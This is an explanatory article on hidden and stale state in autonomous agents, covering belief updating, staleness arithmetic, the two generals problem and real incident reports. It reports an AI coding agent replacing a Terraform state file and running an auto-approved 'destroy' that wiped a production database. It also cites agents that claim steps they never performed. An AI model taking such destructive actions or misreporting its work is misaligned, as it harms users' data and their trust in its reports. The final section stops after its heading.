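# Hidden and stale state in autonomous agents

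## What hidden and stale state are

An autonomous agent is a program that repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and carries it out. It bases each choice on a record, which consists of what it last read, what it stored during earlier work and what its tools returned. State is the set of facts about the environment that determine what an action will do at a given moment. Hidden state is state that the agent's available observations do not reveal. Stale state is a record that was right when the agent made it but no longer is. Both problems also occur outside computing. A card player cannot see face-down cards, and a printed timetable goes out of date. More recently, people have begun to let programs built on large language models delete files, change databases and make payments, often with nobody reading each step beforehand.

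### The agent loop

Most such agents consist of a language model, which takes in and produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The model can open or delete a file only by writing a request, which the harness carries out.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's family of coding agents. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as "run this command and report the output". The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final message.

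So the model's only information about this particular environment is in that text, known as its context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agents, reduces every tool to the same interface, which takes a name and an input and returns a string of text. Some agents also receive screenshots, which go out of date just as text does. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) allows for images and video in its definition of context.

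Nothing in the basic loop updates a string once it has arrived. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the consequence in *CoAgent*, a study of several agents working on the same systems. An agent that reads $x$ and gets $v_0$ will keep using $v_0$ at every later step, even after another program has changed $x$ to $v_1$, unless the harness triggers a new read or passes on news of the change. Leaving old entries alone also saves money, because a model provider can reuse its earlier computation only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Bolin explains that when a setting changes mid-conversation, Codex therefore adds a message at the end, where possible, and leaves the earlier entry as it was.

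The context also has a maximum length. On a long task, the harness may replace the history with a summary or remove old tool results, so the agent can lose a fact it once had unless the harness keeps the full log elsewhere and lets the model look things up in it. Anthropic warns that it is difficult to know in advance which details later steps will need.

*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) names four necessary parts of a harness: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the context, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. For hidden and stale state the management of context and the control mechanisms matter most, because there ordinary code can refresh an old reading or block an action regardless of what the model has written. (Usage varies. Bolin uses "agent" for the harness alone; the commoner sense covers model and harness together.)

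### State, observation and belief

Tool calls divide into reads, which observe state without changing it, and writes, which change it. A read returns an observation, which is distinct from the state itself. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives database contents and user preferences as examples of state, and users' messages and tool output as examples of observations. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's policy as a rule that takes the history of observations and actions and gives a probability to each possible next action. The state is not an input to this rule, so if two environments differ in some vital fact but have so far produced identical text, the agent will behave the same way in both.

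An agent's belief is the set of probabilities that it gives, or should give, to the possible states. Theory prescribes how those probabilities should change with each new observation. Most language-model agents keep no explicit record of their belief. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes the common design: the harness appends each action and observation to a history, and the model implicitly infers the current state from that history each time it picks an action. Here, "belief" describes the agent's behaviour. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) uses the word this way, without assuming that the agent stores a list of probabilities.

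### Four ways the picture can be wrong

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete a storage volume (a virtual disk) that nobody uses any more. The agent lists the company's volumes, finds one named archive-7 that is listed as "not attached to any machine", and deletes it. The storage service carries out every deletion request without checking it. The agent could be wrong that archive-7 is unused, because the decisive fact was hidden, stale, distributed or misreported.

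In the hidden case, archive-7 holds the only copy of tax records that the company must keep, though no machine ever opens them. The listing shows whether archive-7 is attached but not what it is for, and running it again would return the same line. The agent needs another source, perhaps an inventory or the company's retention rules.

In the stale case the listing is correct at 10:00. A colleague attaches archive-7 to a new machine at 10:04, and the agent deletes it at 10:06. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agents that start work from a set of notes, draws the line between this and ignorance: *ERRAND* (2026) assumes that every note was true when the agent received it. The remedy is a new read, as close to the deletion as possible. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an exact definition. Let $o_i$ be what the agent got when it read a resource $R$ at step $i$, and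 let $C^j$ be its context at a later step $j$. Then

$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \ \text{and}\ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R).$$

A stale observation is still in the agent's context, but a new read would return something different. In the paper's example, a shop's configuration file sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more. The agent reads the file, and someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no.

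Not every stale observation does harm. If the threshold had dropped from 100 to 90, the agent's record would be just as stale, but its answer about the order of 60 would be right. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, has a definition that fits this better: an action is stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen when the action lands. The screen can change while the model is reasoning, so even an agent that looks before every step can take a stale action. A new read shortens the gap between checking and acting but cannot eliminate it.

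Now suppose that nobody has touched archive-7, but another team's scheduler has a queued job that will need the volume at midnight. This fact is distributed between the storage service and the scheduler, each of which has an accurate but incomplete record. The agent has to realise that another party has the missing information before it can ask for it.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a case of this sort on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. One agent had to find and repair every service that ran a faulty version of its software. A second agent had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services. The first made its list before the trial copy existed, and the second noted which version to copy before the first had repaired that service. Both reported success, but the cluster ended up with a trial copy of the known faulty version, ready to receive real traffic at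 the next release. Neither agent reasoned badly from what it had read. If they had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have had the good version. Each agent's reading went stale because of work that only the other agent knew about. This is why hidden and stale state often occur together.

A group of agents can also keep false facts in its shared record for some time without any visible error. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "off-query failure" for cases where the group still answers the current question correctly because that question doesn't involve the false facts.

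Last, a tool's report may be wrong. A bug may make the listing show archive-7 as unattached when a machine is using it. Or the service may return "success" for a deletion when the volume is still there, along with customer data that the company has promised to erase. It helps to check the result independently, without relying on the tool's own report. A report can also be wrong without a bug. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists ordinary causes in distributed systems. The network may time out after the server has begun or even finished the work. An operation with several parts may carry out only some of them. Or a completed change may take a while to become visible, so that a read made straight after a write returns the old state.

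The obvious response to the timeout is to try again. Repeating a deletion does no harm, but, as Lyu and colleagues point out, two requests to create an entry create two entries. The delay in visibility is a problem because a new read can itself be out of date. Liu and colleagues define staleness by comparing an old reading with a new one, so if the service returns the same outdated answer twice, the observation does not count as stale even though it is wrong.

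These remedies work only in principle, because the agent has to pick the right one and its context offers little help. Before the deletion, the model sees the same text, "archive-7: not attached to any machine", whether the cause is the tax records, the colleague, the scheduler or the bug.

In another kind of error, the right text reaches the context but the agent mishandles it. In one example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent misses the error and runs further commands that depend on a change that never happened. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such errors, includes agents that claim to have completed steps they did not perform and agents that rely on stored memories without validating them. More information would not obviously prevent these errors.

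### Wrong information and unwarranted confidence

An agent can have wrong information without being too sure of it, or be too sure of information that is right. Suppose the agent's note on archive-7 is four hours old and wrong, but the agent takes the note's age into account. It reads the listing again, finds the volume attached and stops, so the wrong note does no harm. Now suppose the note is still right, but the agent has no good grounds for thinking so and deletes the volume without checking again. The deletion does no harm either, but the agent was still too sure of its note.

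Judging agents only by outcomes will miss that second fault. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of AgentBench, a set of test tasks for agents, which scores its database tasks by comparing the final table with a reference copy. An agent that correctly guesses a record's number gets the same score as one that looked it up.

An agent that recognises that its information may be old can check, ask or stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term "verification gap" for cases where an agent cannot confirm something it needs to know before its next step, either because it is guessing at the present state or because it cannot tell whether its last action worked. They recommend one limited check, followed by a handover to a person if the check settles nothing. If the user can supply the missing information, the agent should ask for exactly that. The agent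 can do all this without having the right information at the outset, as long as it recognises that it might not have it.

According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems store conclusions drawn from noisy observations as if they were settled facts. For example, a system might record "The listing showed no attachment on Tuesday" as "archive-7 is unused", so a later step cannot recover the date or the source. The design in *ERRAND* stores, with each recorded fact, the probability that it no longer holds. This probability rises between checks towards a long-run level, which gives the agent some indication of which old notes to distrust.

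An agent does not automatically drop an old belief when it receives newer evidence. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether an agent detects that a stored belief is out of date, whether it rejects a question that presupposes the old state, and whether it applies the new state in what it does next.

An experiment by Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, comes close to isolating confidence from information. In one of their two environments an agent must fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. "Conservative" agents planned only over connections that they had seen. "Aggressive" agents filled in the missing connections with assumptions, planned all the way to the coin, and planned again whenever the simulator rejected a move. Over 100 such problems and three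 models, the two strategies reached similar success rates. The conservative agents had far fewer rejected moves. The aggressive ones needed about 40% fewer calls to the model, but only when they had received statistics about the building, such as that one room lies east of another 86% of the time. (The conservative agents never received these statistics, so that particular comparison mixes a difference in boldness with a difference in information.)

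Huang and colleagues report that the models treated those percentages nearly as facts. Their evidence comes from the aggressive agents that wrote down their assumptions in a formal language for a separate planning program. That language makes uncertain beliefs hard to express, so the format may account for some of the effect. The statistics were accurate in every test, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent treats a misleading 86% as a certainty.

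### Actions that persist

If the agent guesses wrong in that building, its move is rejected and it has to try again. Much of the reason to worry about hidden and stale state is that mistakes in other environments are harder to undo. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian observe that when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can notice the error and discard the text, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. But a deleted record or a completed payment stays that way whatever the model writes next.

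Suppose the agent is 99% sure, with good reason, that archive-7 is unused, and a fresh read would take ten seconds. If the service keeps deleted volumes for a week and a person can restore one in five minutes, skipping the read loses an average of three seconds (1% of five minutes), so the agent may as well delete the volume without checking. If the deletion is final and the data would take 200 hours to recreate, skipping the read loses an average of two hours, so the agent should check, even though its belief is just as well founded. Now suppose the agent is 99% sure but right only 90% of the time. Skipping the read then loses an average of 30 seconds even when the volume is easy to restore, so the agent should check in that case too. But because it is 99% sure, it would estimate the loss at three seconds and see no reason to check.

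Whether an action can be undone depends partly on preparation. In Lyu and colleagues' system, each tool that writes must register a way to reverse the write before it runs, for instance by saving the configuration it will replace. A deleted volume can be restored only if someone copied it first, and no similar preparation can reverse a sent message.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that long tasks make the problem worse, because an unverified assumption at step two becomes the basis for every later step. An agent that deletes archive-7 may go on to remove its access rights and backup schedule, which would be sensible if the volume really was unused. The agent usually doesn't mention what it did not know or what it assumed, so a person has no opportunity to step in.

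## What theory says an agent should believe about things it cannot see

The decision to spend ten seconds re-reading the listing before deleting archive-7 depended largely on the probability that the volume was unused, and the example assumed a value for it. Work in operations research, and later in artificial intelligence, addresses how an agent should arrive at such a probability, update it after each new reading, and use it to decide when to look again.

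### The belief update

The mathematical treatment goes back at least to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, helped bring it into artificial intelligence, with the example of a robot that has a map of an office building but cannot be sure which corridor it is in. Their model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), has six parts:

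- $S$, the possible states. For archive-7 these might be "attached" and "not attached".
- $A$, the actions open to the agent, such as listing the volumes, asking a colleague or deleting.
- $T(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that the environment ends up in state $s'$ if it was in state $s$ and the agent took action $a$.
- $R(s,a)$, the reward (or loss, if negative) from taking action $a$ in state $s$.
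- $\Omega$, the possible observations, such as the lines of text that the listing can return.
- $O(o\mid s',a)$, the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation $o$ but never the state $s$. The model has no separate category for actions that only gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that most actions both change the world and provide information. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also loses time, and one that crashes into a wall also learns that the corridor is a dead end.

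Suppose the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and gets observation $o$. Its new belief in each state $s'$ should be

$$b'(s') \propto O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s} T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

For each state $s$ that the environment might have been in, the agent multiplies its old belief $b(s)$ by the probability $T$ that the action leads from $s$ to $s'$. The sum of these products is the probability of $s'$ before the agent takes the new observation into account. The agent then multiplies the sum by $O$, the probability of the observation if the environment is now in $s'$. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The results do not yet add up to 1, so the agent divides each by their total.

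Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row. Square 3 is the goal, and the other three look exactly alike. A move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent with a wall in its path stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east and does not see the goal. The sum gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the four squares. The agent would have seen the goal from square 3, so $O$ is zero there, and dividing the rest by their total gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the agent tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is in square 4, even though squares 1 and 2 look the same, because it kept track of its own moves.

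If the agent computes $b$ correctly from a correct model, the rest of its history adds no information about the present state. It could discard every old reading and keep only the probabilities in $b$. Most language-model agents instead keep the old readings and no probabilities, although some experimental software now maintains explicit beliefs for them.

### Why the likeliest state is not enough

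Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent needs to know how unsure it is before it can tell whether to look for more information. They therefore reject, as a general method, the simpler approach of keeping only the most probable state and acting as though it were certain. In their example, an agent faces two doors. Opening one leads to a tiger and a penalty of 100, and opening the other brings a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

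Suppose the agent has only one action left and believes with probability $p$ that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is then worth $10p - 100(1-p)$, or $110p - 100$, on average. That beats the $-1$ from listening only if $p$ is above 0.9. An agent that treats the likeliest state as certain would open the door at $p = 0.51$, for an average loss of about 44. (With no further action to come, listening is useful only as the cheapest way to leave both doors shut.)

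When the agent can go on acting indefinitely, listening is worthwhile because it leads to better choices later. If the agent starts out thinking both sides are equally likely, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.97 that the tiger is on that side. If each sound is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five, so it has to remember more when its readings are less accurate.

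An agent that records only the most likely state loses track of how sure it was. An agent that is 55% sure that archive-7 is unused and one that is 99.9% sure would both record it as unused, but only the first has much to gain from checking again.

### How an old reading decays

Stale state isolates one part of the update. The agent read a fact correctly and has not looked since, so there is no observation for $O$ to weigh, and the belief changes only through $T$. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out the arithmetic for copies of web pages, which search engines must revisit to keep current. They assume that changes arrive at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate $\lambda$ (a Poisson process). The probability that no change has arrived by time $t$ is then

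$$e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.02 per minute, so the fact stays true for 50 minutes on average, and the agent last checked it 30 minutes ago. The probability that it is still true is $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55. If a wrong action causes a loss of 1,000, acting at once has an expected loss of about 451.

Now suppose the agent can check the fact first, at a loss of 5, and act 0.1 minute (six seconds) later. If the check confirms the fact, the chance that it changes in that time is $1 - e^{-0.002}$, or 0.2%, which adds an expected loss of 2, for a total of about 7. Nearly half of the checks will find that the fact has changed, and in those cases the agent stops and loses only 5. The average loss is therefore about 6.

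A check of a very recent reading would be a waste. Write $L$ for the loss from a wrong action, $c$ for the cost of a check and $\delta$ for the delay between check and action. Checking pays when

$$L\,(1-e^{-\lambda t}) > c + L\,(1-e^{-\lambda \delta}).$$

For small $x$, $1-e^{-x}$ is very close to $x$, so the condition becomes roughly

$$t > \delta + \frac{c}{\lambda L}.$$

With the figures above, checking becomes worthwhile after 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 minutes, or about 21 seconds. If the loss from a wrong action were only 100, that time would be a little over two and a half minutes. If the loss were 1,000 but the fact changed only once a day on average, it would be about seven minutes.

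The calculation assumes that the original reading was right, that the check is accurate, and that $\lambda$ stays constant. It also assumes that the job is worth doing if the fact still holds, since otherwise the agent could avoid all loss by doing nothing, and that six seconds' delay does no harm in itself. Finally, a fact that changes is supposed to stay changed. Volumes are sometimes attached and then detached again. If archive-7 switched in either direction at 0.02 a minute, a 30-minute-old reading of "not attached" would be right with probability 0.65, and for ever older readings the figure would settle at 0.5. (The stored probabilities in *ERRAND* level off in the same way.)

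The same formula covers the check-to-use gap, the time between reading a fact and acting on it, because the fact can change during that time. If a model reasons for two minutes between its read and its write, the risk of a change is $1-e^{-0.04}$, or 3.9%, and the expected loss at 1,000 is 39. Shortening the gap to six seconds reduces the expected loss to 2. If a wrong action lost a million, the expected loss with a six-second gap would still be 2,000, and a further check would not help, since it would have a gap of its own. Closing the gap requires a mechanism that works at the moment of the write, such as a lock or a transaction.

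Refreshing the agent's records on a timer is a weaker protection. By Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas, a harness that re-read our fact every 30 minutes would have a correct copy 75% of the time. If it made the same number of reads at random moments, the share would drop to about 63%, because some reads would come close together and leave long gaps between others. They also found that, when the number of reads is fixed, it is sometimes a mistake to re-read faster-changing items more often, because a copy of something that changes every second or so is wrong again almost immediately.

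### Signals that barely distinguish the states

When state is hidden but nothing in the environment changes while the agent looks, $T$ leaves the belief unchanged and only $O$ matters. Machine maintenance is a traditional example. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) describes a controller that cannot see a system's internal condition and observes only outputs that are probabilistically related to it.

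Let a system be either sound or broken, with equal probability, and let a health signal read "fine" 90% of the time when the system is sound and 60% of the time when it is broken. The agent takes one reading and gets "fine". Its belief that the system is sound should now be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.6.$$

A "fine" reading raises the agent's belief that the system is sound by only ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%. A sound system produces that reading 90% of the time and a broken one 60% of the time, so each "fine" multiplies the odds that the system is sound by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, the agent needs eight in a row to pass 95%. An alarm is stronger evidence. Alarms come 10% of the time from a sound system and 40% of the time from a broken one, so a single alarm lowers the belief from 50% to 20%.

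Eight readings help this much only if their errors are independent. If the signal comes from a status page that the server recalculates once an hour, eight readings within a minute give the agent no more evidence than one.

If the signal instead reads "fine" 90% of the time in both conditions, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the belief stays at 50% however many readings the agent takes. The listing of archive-7 is equally uninformative about the tax records, so the agent can learn about them only from another source.

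### What a reading is worth

Ronald Howard, who taught decision analysis at Stanford, described in 1966 how to calculate the value of such readings. The value of information is the difference between the expected result of the best choice available now and the expected result if the agent can see the reading before choosing. Kaelbling and colleagues connect this to their own model, in which an agent should act to reduce its uncertainty only if the expected improvement exceeds the loss incurred by doing so. In the stale case above, a check reduced the expected loss by about 450, and making the check incurred a loss of 5.

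The choice is closer in the health signal example. Suppose that relying on a broken system means a loss of 1,000, while waiting for an engineer means a loss of 450. Without a reading, relying on the system has an expected loss of 500, so the agent should wait. The signal will read "fine" 75% of the time, and relying on the system then has an expected loss of 400. The other 25% of the time, the agent gets an alarm and waits. The average loss is 412.5 with the reading and 450 without it, so the reading is worth up to 37.5.

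If the loss from waiting were only 300, the agent should wait after either result. One reading would still change its belief, but it would be worth nothing because neither result could change what the agent does. Three readings together could be worth something, since three "fine" results in a row would lower the expected loss from relying on the system to about 229, below the loss from waiting.

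*Information Perishing and Replenishment* (Grum, 1977), a thesis written under Howard, examines how the value of information depends on time. In one of Howard's examples, a company bidding for a contract gains an average of 1/96 of a unit of profit by learning its own costs exactly. Grum pointed out that this figure holds only if the information arrives in time and is still fresh when the company bids. He proved that information in the form of a probability distribution always loses value, and that for a Markov process the transition probabilities set an upper limit on the rate of loss.

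In his first example, a process moves between two states. At each step it leaves state 1 with probability 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.8. A player earns 100 for naming the current state correctly and loses 100 otherwise. With no readings, the best policy is always to name state 2, which earns 5.88 on average. With a fresh reading, the player earns the full 100. A reading one step old is wrong about 85% of the time, so a player who treats it as current loses about 69 on average. A player who knows how the process moves will instead name the opposite state and earn about 69. An old reading that is probably false can therefore still be valuable, provided the player applies $T$ to it. After two steps the reading is worth about 49, and eventually it is worth no more than having no reading.

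### After a lost reply

So far the agent has been able to read its environment. When it sends a request over a network and gets no answer, it faces a problem that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, known as the coordinated attack problem or two generals problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) credits the problem to Gray, who published it in 1978.

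Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn". He will not attack unless he knows that B received the message, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B knows that A will not attack unless the acknowledgement arrives, so B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, and so on. Because this chain has no end, the generals never attack, even if every messenger gets through.

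To prove this by contradiction, suppose that some procedure works, and take one that needs the fewest delivered messages. It needs at least one, because otherwise B would not know of the plan. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the procedure never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the last message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so a procedure with fewer messages would also work, which contradicts the assumption that this one needed the fewest.

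Halpern and Moses explain the result with an exact definition of knowledge. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from its actual one. Suppose an agent asks a bank to make a payment and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, or the bank may have made the payment and the network lost the reply. The agent has the same history in both cases, so it does not know whether the payment went through, and it cannot find out by reasoning over its context.

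A probability is more useful than saying that the agent does not know. Suppose the network loses 1% of requests and, independently, 1% of replies, and that the bank carries out every request it receives. Before sending, the agent can be 99% sure that the payment will go through. If no reply arrives, the request and the reply are almost equally likely to have been lost, so the agent's belief that the payment went through should drop to about 50%. If it then sends the payment again, it will pay twice about half the time.

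The agent can check the account instead. If the payment is there, the agent knows it went through. If it isn't, the request may just be delayed, and on a network with no limit on delays, the agent can't rule that out however long it waits.

The agent needs only a successful reply, which is less than the generals need. Halpern and Moses show that the generals must have *common knowledge* of the attack: both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. They prove that when messages can always fail, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without messages. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, it can become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Two agents would face the generals' problem if they had to switch a service over at the same instant and guarantee that neither would ever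 do it alone. Most tasks require less. For example, they may allow a small chance of failure or let one agent complete the switch shortly after the other.

Their term *distributed knowledge* fits the earlier case in which another team's scheduler had a job waiting for archive-7. Someone with all the information in both the storage service and the scheduler would know that the deletion was unsafe.

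### What a real agent does not know

Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model of its environment. The agent chooses actions by the reward it expects under its own belief. They argue that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities, so this method does not reward wishful thinking. An agent with a wrong model can apply every formula above correctly and still be far too confident.

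The rate $\lambda$ is usually a guess. Cho and Garcia-Molina report that a constant rate for each page described changes well in data from 270 websites over more than four months. But Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016), in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, argue that systems driven by people often behave differently. Changes may come in bursts, with a few very long gaps between them, and the rate may shift over time. They also show that evenly spaced reads give the least staleness for a given number of reads, but the reads may fall into step with the changes. An agent that reads a file at nine every morning, just before someone edits it, could have an out-of-date copy nearly all day.

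Mistakes about $\lambda$ matter more for some decisions than others. Suppose half of an agent's facts change at a rate of 0.04 a minute and the rest never change, so the average rate is still 0.02. After 21 seconds, the risk that a randomly chosen fact has changed is 0.7%, the same as with a constant rate, so the threshold for checking hardly moves. After two hours, the probability that the fact has not changed is 0.50, whereas the constant-rate formula gives 0.09. The agent also can't easily learn the rate from its own readings, because several changes between two reads look like one. If a value changes every ten minutes on average and the agent reads it every half hour, counting the differences would suggest a change about every 32 minutes.

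Leaving a state off the list of possibilities can do more damage. If a state starts with zero probability and no other state leads to it, it stays at zero whatever the agent observes, because the update only multiplies and adds existing probabilities. Suppose an agent starts with even odds on whether archive-7 is attached, and assumes that each listing has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. After three listings of "not attached", it would put the chance that the volume is attached at about one in a million. But suppose the listing never makes random errors, and instead there is a 1% chance that a bug has frozen it at "not attached". The true chance that the volume is attached is then about one in a hundred, however many times the agent checks. The agent's estimate was almost exactly right after one listing, but the next two made it overconfident because its states did not include a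 frozen listing.

The agent may also misjudge the loss. Suppose it assumes archive-7 is scratch space and estimates the loss from a mistaken deletion at 10. Acting on the 30-minute-old reading then has an expected loss of 4.5, which is less than the loss of 5 from checking, so the agent deletes the volume without checking. If the true loss is 1,000, the expected loss is actually 451, and the agent could not have learned this from the listing.

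## Case reports of automated systems that acted on a wrong picture of their environment

The calculations above used invented figures and an invented storage volume. Real systems have made the same kinds of mistake, and in several cases their owners have published enough detail to work out the state the system acted on, the real state, and what the system could have read instead.

### A stale check at Amazon Web Services

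Late on 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, blocked new connections to DynamoDB, one of its main database services, in its northern Virginia region. The fault lasted nearly three hours and disrupted many services that depend on DynamoDB. It arose in conventional automation that did not use a language model.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs, the Planner and the Enactor, that keep DynamoDB's entries current. The Planner monitors the servers that receive traffic and periodically writes a new plan listing which ones to use. Three copies of the Enactor run independently. Each picks up the latest plan and writes it to the directory, one endpoint (a name that clients connect to) at a time.

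Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. That was normally enough, because applying a plan took little time. On 19 October one Enactor had to retry several updates and fell far behind. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them to every endpoint. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one, relying on a check that had been correct when it started but was now stale.

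The faster Enactor had just begun a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one that Enactor has applied. It deleted the slow Enactor's plan, although that plan was now in force. This removed every address for the endpoint.

Two programs therefore acted on a wrong picture. The slow Enactor treated its plan as the newest, and the clean-up treated an old plan as safe to delete. The slow Enactor could have compared the two plans again just before each write. AWS did make each write a transaction, which prevented two Enactors from leaving an endpoint with a mixture of two plans. But an Enactor could still apply an old plan in full, because the check that the plan was current came earlier, outside the transaction.

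The automation could not repair the damage either, because deleting the active plan left every Enactor unable to apply another. Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the directory entries by 2:25, but some clients had to wait until 2:40 for their saved copies of the old ones to expire.

Similar errors followed that day in the AWS subsystem that tests the servers distributing network traffic and removes unhealthy ones from the directory. The subsystem began using new machines before their network settings had reached them, so some tests failed even though the servers being tested were working. The results flipped between "failing" and "healthy", and the subsystem kept removing working servers and putting them back. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off part of the automatic removal. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can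 remove this way, a safeguard that works even when the test results are wrong.

The customer support site failed for a different reason. AWS had designed it to bypass a subsystem holding account data if that subsystem did not respond successfully. During the outage the subsystem responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not trigger and the site locked out legitimate customers.

Another part of AWS had a stronger safeguard, which kept it from acting on old information. The program that manages the physical servers holds a lease on each one, which lapses unless the program completes a regular check. AWS will not start a new customer machine on a server whose lease has lapsed. With DynamoDB down, the checks failed and leases gradually expired. Requests for new machines then failed, some with an "insufficient capacity" error, but machines already running stayed healthy. Renewing so many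 leases at once overwhelmed the program, and launches did not begin to succeed again until 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise acknowledged in its recall notice the following month that the car should have stayed where it was. Stopping in traffic has risks too, but a system that detected its own uncertainty about the collision would have had a strong reason to stay still until someone looked under the car.

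### DataTalks.Club: a missing record, then the wrong one

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a small website to AWS. By about 11 p.m., the agent had deleted the live systems of another site, the DataTalks.Club course platform, along with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

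The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file and operates as though anything missing from that file does not exist.

Grigorev had put both sites into one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. He had also recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform on the new computer, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create them all again. Grigorev noticed that it was creating far too many resources, asked the agent why, and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

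Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. The tool was a sensible source because it queries the account directly and does not depend on the state file. While the agent worked, he fetched the old state file from his other computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one.

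The agent then reported that it could not finish the job that way and would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on Terraform's list. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates and so should remove them. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command would have deleted the duplicates if the earlier file had still been in place, but the list now contained the production database, the network and the servers.

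Terraform had no record of production at the start of the evening but had a good one by the end, which made "destroy" far more dangerous. The mistaken belief was about which record the command would use. The agent had this information because it had replaced the file itself, but Grigorev had not noticed the replacement. Either of them could have had Terraform list what it was about to delete. Terraform normally shows this list and waits for confirmation, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the loss came from a command with automatic approval.

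*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, *Fortune*, 2026) gives the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Terraform could not have deleted production from an empty list, so the deletion also required the restored file and the choice of "destroy".

Grigorev had counted on automatic nightly backups. The deletion request removed those too, and his AWS console showed no snapshots, although its event log recorded one from 2 a.m. AWS support staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows.

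### PocketOS: a deletion in the wrong environment

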